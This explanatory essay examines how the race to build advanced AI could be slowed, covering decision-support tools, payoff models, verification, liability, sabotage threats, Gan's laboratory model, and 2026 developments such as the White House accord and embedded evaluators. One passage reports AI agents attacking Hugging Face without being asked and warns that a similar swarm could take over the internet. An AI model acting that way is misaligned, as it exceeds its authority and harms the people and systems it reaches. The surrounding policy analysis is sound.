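AI systems could help decision-makers much more than a calculator can. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) argues for speeding up the development of three kinds of tools. The first would improve judgment, for example by forecasting or checking facts. The second would help rivals cooperate, by searching for agreements both would accept or verifying that each was complying. The third would address particular dangers, for example by automating AI safety research or detecting new pathogens. Companies will build many of these tools anyway, but Forethought argues that having a protective tool even a few months sooner could matter if it then arrived before the danger it was meant for. Building such a tool also doesn't require anyone else's consent, unlike slowing down a dangerous technology.

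80,000 Hours' *Using AI to enhance societal decision making* makes a similar case for tools that improve judgment and cooperation, but recommends the work to fewer people. It suggests that a few hundred people should enter the field for now, whereas Forethought would like perhaps 30% of people working on existential risk to focus on AI tools of all three kinds. The 80,000 Hours article draws heavily on Forethought's, so the two are not independent support. Both argue from what such tools might do, and neither reports a trial in which such a tool improved an important decision.

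Trials of AI advice in ordinary decisions have had mixed results. Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues (2025) gave 991 people an AI assistant while they answered six forecasting questions. Those with a strong assistant were 24% to 28% more accurate than those with a weaker one that gave no numerical predictions. An assistant designed to be overconfident also helped. Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave small-business owners in Kenya either an AI mentor or an ordinary business guide. The mentor made no difference on average, but owners who had been doing well did about 15% better with it, and those who had been struggling did about 8% worse.

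Both trials used models that are now well out of date, and current systems forecast far better. But the Kenyan result may depend on more than the quality of the model, because owners, like ministers, still have to decide what to ask and which suggestions to follow.

Advice can also change people's minds without informing them. In experiments with almost 77,000 people in Britain, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) found that the methods that made AI models more persuasive on political questions also tended to make them less accurate. An official convinced by such a model would have little reason to suspect that its claims were less accurate. In Pham and colleagues' race experiment, one sentence about the executive's taste for risk could reverse a model's strategy. A government that relies on AI advice should therefore record the model's instructions as well as its answer, and put the same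 question to a model told to argue the other side.

People may also lose skills they stop using. After four Polish clinics introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies, doctors working without it found growths in 22% of patients, down from 28%. Other changes in the clinics over the same months could also explain the drop. If the effect is real, it would be a particular problem for rare decisions, because officials would get little practice and might have to act when the AI was unavailable or under attack.

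How better advice affects a race depends on what the advice helps with. In the original launch example, the developer launches now because it cannot tell whether its rival will hold off for a year. Suppose an AI system could predict this reliably. The developer would wait if the rival was going to hold off, and launch now otherwise. Its expected value would rise from 60 to 78, and the risk to everyone would fall from 10% to 5.5%.

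Suppose instead that the advice helps with strategy. In the version where each developer loses 400 in a disaster, if the rival waits, waiting is worth 55.4 and launching is worth 50. If AI advice let a developer exploit a head start more fully, raising the value of winning by launching early from 100 to 110, launching would be worth 59. Excellent advice to both developers would then put them in a prisoner's dilemma, when they could otherwise have trusted each other to wait.

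Forethought and 80,000 Hours recognise that such tools could help a small group seize power. 80,000 Hours recommends making them widely available, and favours fact-checking over tools for planning or persuasion. Wide access prevents one side from gaining an advantage, but it would not help in the second example, where both developers have the same tool. A system that let each developer verify that the other was waiting would be more useful there than one that helped each of them win.

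## What can slow a race when no side will stop first?

Governments, and sometimes the developers themselves, could slow a race with common rules, inspections, conditional promises, liability, joint projects or threats of sabotage. The launch example shows how much each measure would have to change a rival's calculation. In the original version, where each developer loses 300 in a disaster, launching beats waiting by 3.6 if the rival waits and by 36 if the rival launches.

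### Rules, inspections and promises

A *common rule* is a limit that binds every competitor at once. Suppose a regulator fines any developer that launches early. The expected fine is the size of the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught. If it is above 3.6, waiting is the best reply to a rival that waits. If it is above 36, waiting is best whatever the rival does. The expected fine therefore has to be ten times as large when developers distrust each other as when they trust each other.

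Such a rule fails if it doesn't cover every competitor. A developer that obeys while a foreign rival launches gets −12, but it would get 24 if it launched too. Competitors can also move the race to something the rule leaves out. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 capped the total tonnage of battleships and aircraft carriers, and the countries that signed it then competed in building cruisers.

*Verification* changes what a side believes about its rival. If each developer would lose 400 in a disaster, the example becomes a trust dilemma, in which waiting is the better choice only for a developer that is at least 87% sure the other will wait. Suppose that a developer is only 70% sure, and that inspectors never accuse an honest developer but catch only half of those that cheat. A clean report then raises its confidence to 0.7/(0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5), or 82%, which is not enough. If the inspectors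 catch 80% of cheats, a clean report raises it to 92%, which is enough.

Inspectors can count chips and measure electricity use more easily than they can spot a better training method. A company may also refuse to let in anyone who could carry its secrets to a rival. In the original version, verification alone is not enough, because a developer that is certain its rival will wait still gains 3.6 by launching. Someone also has to punish cheating, or the rival has to see it in time to respond.

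A *conditional commitment* takes effect only if others make it too. It removes the outcome that each side fears most, in which it waits and its rival launches. If both developers can make such a commitment binding, they are choosing between 56.4 each and 24 each, and a developer loses nothing by signing if the other refuses. Governments used this idea in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer. The treaty could take effect only after at least eleven parties, accounting for two-thirds of world consumption of the harmful chemicals, had ratified it. It also restricted trade with countries that stayed out.

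However, if an agreement takes effect only once every side joins, any one of them can block it. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 cannot take effect until 44 named countries ratify it, and in 2025 it was still not in force. Conditions can also be too vague. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence first, but it left the details to later agreements.

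### Liability, joint projects and sabotage

A disaster would harm both developers, but only the one that caused it would owe damages. Suppose that if both launch, each is equally likely to be responsible. With damages of more than 38, a developer would do best to wait if its rival waits. With damages of more than 720, it would do best to wait even if its rival launches.

But a company cannot pay more than it owns, and after human extinction nobody would be left to sue. The law professor Gabriel Weil has therefore proposed punitive damages for smaller accidents that could have been much worse, so that companies pay for the risk while they still exist. Governments may also shield an industry they want to grow from liability, as the US Congress did in 1957 when it capped what the owners of nuclear power stations would owe after an accident.

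A joint project removes the competition between its members. If the two developers merged and counted both sets of gains and losses, launching now would be worth 48 to them together, and waiting would be worth 112.8. The merged project could still ignore harm to everyone else, and it would give a few people a great deal of power.

Rivals also have to agree on who gives up what first. In 1946 the United States proposed that an international authority control all dangerous nuclear work. The United States wanted inspections in place before it gave up its bombs, while the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and the plan failed.

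States that cannot agree could threaten each other instead. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that states can deter a bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it, with cyberattacks or even strikes on data centres. Suppose a developer that launches early and is successfully sabotaged gets only 20, the value of losing. If its rival waits, a chance of successful sabotage above 9% makes launching the worse choice.

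That is a low bar, but the threat has its own dangers. A state that expects an attack has reason to hide its project, spread it over many sites or finish sooner. Its rival has to guess how close the project is to finishing, and could start a war by guessing wrong.

### How much could a common rule achieve?

The payoffs in the launch example are invented. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan studies a more detailed scenario with three competing laboratories. It covers the *takeoff period*, from the first AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory spends 5% of its computing power on safety research and chooses how to divide the rest between capability research and serving customers. A catastrophe at any laboratory destroys the value of all three. Otherwise, one of them wins a commercial prize,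 and a year's head start multiplies a laboratory's odds of beating a rival by 2.5.

Let V, the value of a month, be how much the total hazard falls if every laboratory takes a month longer. When they all delay together, nobody's chance of winning changes, and the only loss is that profits come later, which Gan counts as r a month. A shared rule that maximises their combined profits therefore slows them until V = r.

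A laboratory that delays alone lowers the hazard by only V/N, where N is the number of laboratories. It also becomes less likely to win the prize. That costs it κ(N − 1)π/N, where κ measures how much a month's lead matters and π is the prize's share of everything the laboratories have at stake. It stops slowing down when the benefit equals the cost:

V/N = r + κ(N − 1)π/N, so V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Gan uses r = 0.25%, κ = 7.5% and π = 0.5. Under a common rule, the laboratories accept another month of delay if it removes at least 0.25% of hazard. When they race, it has to remove at least 8.3%, or 33 times as much. The contest for the prize adds 7.5 points of the difference. The other 0.5 points come from the *hazard externality*, which arises because each laboratory counts what it would lose in a catastrophe but not what the other two would lose.

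The table shows what happens if one or both of these forces are removed. The 37-month figure in its second row follows from Gan's formula for arrival dates.

| | Computing power spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing, but each counts the losses it causes the others | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| No contest for the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
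| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

A common rule lowers the risk by 69 points. Removing the contest alone lowers it by 63, and removing the externality alone lowers it by 42. These sum to more than 69 because the two forces multiply each other. A laboratory that ignores two-thirds of the losses it could cause will take three times as much risk for any gain, including a better chance of the prize. The contest therefore accounts for 63 points if it is removed first but only 27 if it is removed second. The average of the two is 65% of the total reduction.

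The 18 months and the 75% are both assumptions from the AI Futures Project's scenario. Gan also assumed that racing laboratories use half their computing power for capability research, and set κ to a value that would make them choose to. This guaranteed that the contest would account for any speed the other forces could not explain.

If the risk at full speed is 25% instead, a common rule lowers it to 3.8%. The contest then accounts for 44% of the gap on average, slightly less than the externality. If the risk at full speed is below about 12%, the model cannot reproduce the assumed speed, because the laboratories would go faster than that even without a contest. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5% to 10%, although those estimates do not assume a race at full speed.

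The common rule in the model is also close to a pause. Progress continues mainly because the laboratories' computing power doubles every six months whatever they do. At that rate, it would be about 2,900 times as large after 69 months. Investors might not pay for that growth while AI was improving so slowly. If the delay is limited to one year, the rule removes only 28 points of risk.

### One laboratory's restraint

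A single laboratory that limits itself achieves much less. If one of the three cuts its capability research to 0.06% of its computing power, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The risk falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction if the same limit bound all three. By Gan's formulas, the careful laboratory's own chance of winning the prize would fall from a third to about 1%, while its two rivals could still cause the catastrophe.

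Gan's most surprising result is that open source could slow the race as much as a common rule. If every laboratory immediately publishes each capability finding, none can get ahead, so the contest disappears. Each laboratory's research also moves all three forward together, so a laboratory can't bring its own profits closer without increasing the danger at all three. Its best choice is then the same as under the common rule, V = r.

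Real publication would fall short of this. A laboratory that released its findings six months late would have a six-month head start, and one that kept some research private would still gain from racing. Published findings would also reach foreign rivals, which the model leaves out, and anyone who wanted to misuse them. Trying to slow the race through open source would be risky because nobody can take back a published method.

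### The call to pace AI

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training their most powerful AI systems for at least six months. No leading company paused. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a pause made little sense then because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from the extra time. By September 2026 he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

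Amodei gave two reasons for the change. The first was that AI had begun to help build its successors, a process called *recursive self-improvement*, and its progress had been drastically faster since the summer. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, although nobody had asked them to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet.

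His plan has three steps. First, each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Then companies in democracies agree, with their governments' help, on safety standards and limits to the speed of progress. Finally, democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step and did not make it conditional on anyone else.

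Martin reports in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that within a day of Amodei's call for restraint, leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed with him. Such statements can correct a judgment error, since investors and politicians who had dismissed the danger heard about it from the people building the technology. They do less to solve the collective action problem. Every company gains when its rivals slow down, so even one that planned to exploit their restraint would call for a slowdown.

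Martin thinks Anthropic and OpenAI saw their position as a kind of prisoner's dilemma. Both were preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations above a trillion dollars, and AI stocks fell after the calls for a slowdown. A chief executive who sincerely wanted to go slower would have had to explain this to shareholders. Altman did say that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's share sale, which was a more costly signal than a statement of support.

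Agreeing on a speed could also be illegal. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, arguing that public support for a slowdown from the companies' leaders amounted to an unlawful agreement among competitors. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (Associated Press, September 2026) also reports that Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow waiver from antitrust law, while Altman had said that safety work didn't have to wait for one.

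Antitrust law exists for good reason, since companies that agree to produce less can usually charge more. Gan suggests treating limits on research speed separately from agreements on prices or output, but does not claim that an exemption would be harmless. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce for *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed a formal exemption and preferred guidance from regulators. If a legislature set the limit, the companies would not need to agree on one.

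### China

A limit on American companies would not apply to their Chinese rivals. So far the two governments have moved towards sharing warnings, but not towards agreeing on a pace for AI development. When President Trump hosted a Chinese state visit in September, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could keep one government from mistaking an accident for an attack, but neither would learn from it how fast the other is developing AI.

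In October, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, October 2026) reports that the commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse. The controls would restrict who gets Chinese technology, but they would not restrict how quickly Chinese companies develop it.

American export controls on chips can lengthen the American lead, which gives American companies more room to slow down. But they also give China less reason to trust an American proposal for mutual restraint. Amodei wants the United States to keep the controls and pursue cooperation on safety at the same time.

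### What the White House accord changes

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry.
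2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls as well.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord contains no penalties and no limit on speed, and it leaves open whether the steps should later become law. Trump called it morally binding. He told reporters that the companies were "going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*).

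The four layers mainly address judgment errors. An auditor may find a fault that the engineers missed, and a board that reads the report can't later claim ignorance. But a company that knows the danger and races because its rivals do could pass every audit.

Gan tested what better safety work could achieve without a speed limit. If every laboratory used 25% of its computing power for safety instead of 5%, the risk in a race would fall from 75% to 53.6%. The laboratories would offset part of the benefit by raising capability research from 50% to 75%. With the same share for safety, a common rule would reduce the risk to 4.1%. The accord does not specify any share for safety. Gan also did not model the audits, which could prevent some accidents.

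Supporters value the accord as something every signatory could accept. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg described it as a start and not the only thing the companies would ever do, according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard 'super intelligence'* (2026). Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, also considers it a positive step in many ways, but one that leaves questions unanswered.

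The companies made the accord more specific in December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that all six agreed to form a monitoring team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January, they are to have minimum internal standards for these controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. The promises are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

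Outsiders can check whether a company has hired an auditor, but they will find it harder to judge whether the auditor is any good. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary from inside the auditing business, warns that auditors who do the work properly can be undercut by those who don't. A company that chooses its own auditor also has a reason to prefer a lenient one.

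Embedded evaluators may be harder to fool. In October, Anthropic gave six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, access similar to its own staff's. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, October 2026) says that the company cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR and three other organisations. Embedded evaluators could verify a promise to go slower, which would address the distrust between companies, but the companies have not yet agreed on a speed.

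### Limits on speed and capability

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement and control the pace of the most advanced AI. The speed limits are the part that would change the race, because they would bind a company's rivals as well as the company itself.

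On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that laboratories agree on how far AI may exceed human ability. The limit would rise over time, but a company could pass each level only after showing it had adequate safeguards. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, November 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring capability by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

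Such a limit could reduce the uncertainty that led most groups to fail in the threshold games. If all the companies agreed on a number and were sure to be penalized for exceeding it, each would know where to stop and what penalty it would face for going further. They might still set the number too high.

The choice of which number to limit matters a great deal. On 4 December, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published the company's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued against relying on the measure. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Anthropic, December 2026) says that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A limit on it would also push companies towards reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. They would then race on whatever the rule did not measure, much as navies did with cruisers.

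A limit could combine several measures, including computing power and performance on difficult tasks, so that a company could not escape it by evading only one. It would also need inspectors, a penalty and some way to include companies that had not signed. The exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic has produced none of these, but it addresses how to design a common rule, which the accord did not attempt.

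No step so far deals directly with the externality. The audits and proposed limits might make a catastrophe less likely, but none of them makes a company pay more if it endangers other people. An agreement among six American companies also can't prevent a developer that is more optimistic than all of them from going ahead.

### Who would gain from a slower race?

Some people think the companies are right to race, for two main reasons. Powerful AI could save many lives, so each year of delay would mean deaths that could have been prevented. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, accepts this. And if democracies slow down, an authoritarian state might build the technology first. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reads the accord itself as an instruction to the companies to press ahead and police themselves.

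A national rule can't safely last much longer than the country's lead. By Gan's figures, a rule in a country with a one-year lead could reduce the risk from 75% to 47%, but not to 5.8%. The country might reasonably use only part of its lead, because using all of it would leave it level with its rival. The argument about rivals is therefore strong against a long slowdown by one country alone, but weaker against a short one or an agreement that both countries can verify. If the lead is already close to zero, even a short slowdown could let the rival win.

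Others suspect the companies of protecting their own interests. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed slowing it, and objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Gan's model supports part of this worry. If every laboratory obeys the same speed limit, the gaps between them stay the same, so the leader stays ahead. The rule Gan calls coordination also maximises the laboratories' profits rather than public welfare.

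Amodei defends Anthropic's position by saying a successful company can pull others towards better practices. When recruits join because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then take more interest in the practice. This could reward caution without any agreement between companies. But Amodei also admits that the approach works best for the company in the lead, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

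A self-interested proposal can still be a good one. Critics can check who sets the limit, whether it restricts the leader at least as much as smaller rivals, and whether companies can still compete on price. A law that gave these decisions to a regulator would be much harder to mistake for a cartel than a private agreement would be.

Finally, some people doubt that there is much danger, and if they are right, a long delay would be a serious mistake. The median superforecaster in the 2022 tournament put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, so even a perfect safety measure could remove no more than that. Bostrom's model of what is best for people now alive puts the loss from each year of waiting at about 2.5% of the value of success. If both figures are right, even a year's delay would lose several times as much as it could save, though this comparison leaves out later generations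 and lesser catastrophes.

Doubters have less reason to oppose a rule that slows a company only when it cannot show that its system is safe. The AI Futures Project has proposed such a rule, in which outside assessors would estimate each company's risk and the government would cap it. The project judges that this would cut the risk in its scenario from 75% to about 40%. If AI is as safe as the doubters think, good assessors should usually find that it is, and the company could continue at close to full speed. Doubters could still fairly complain if the assessors treated every gap in the evidence as a sign of danger.
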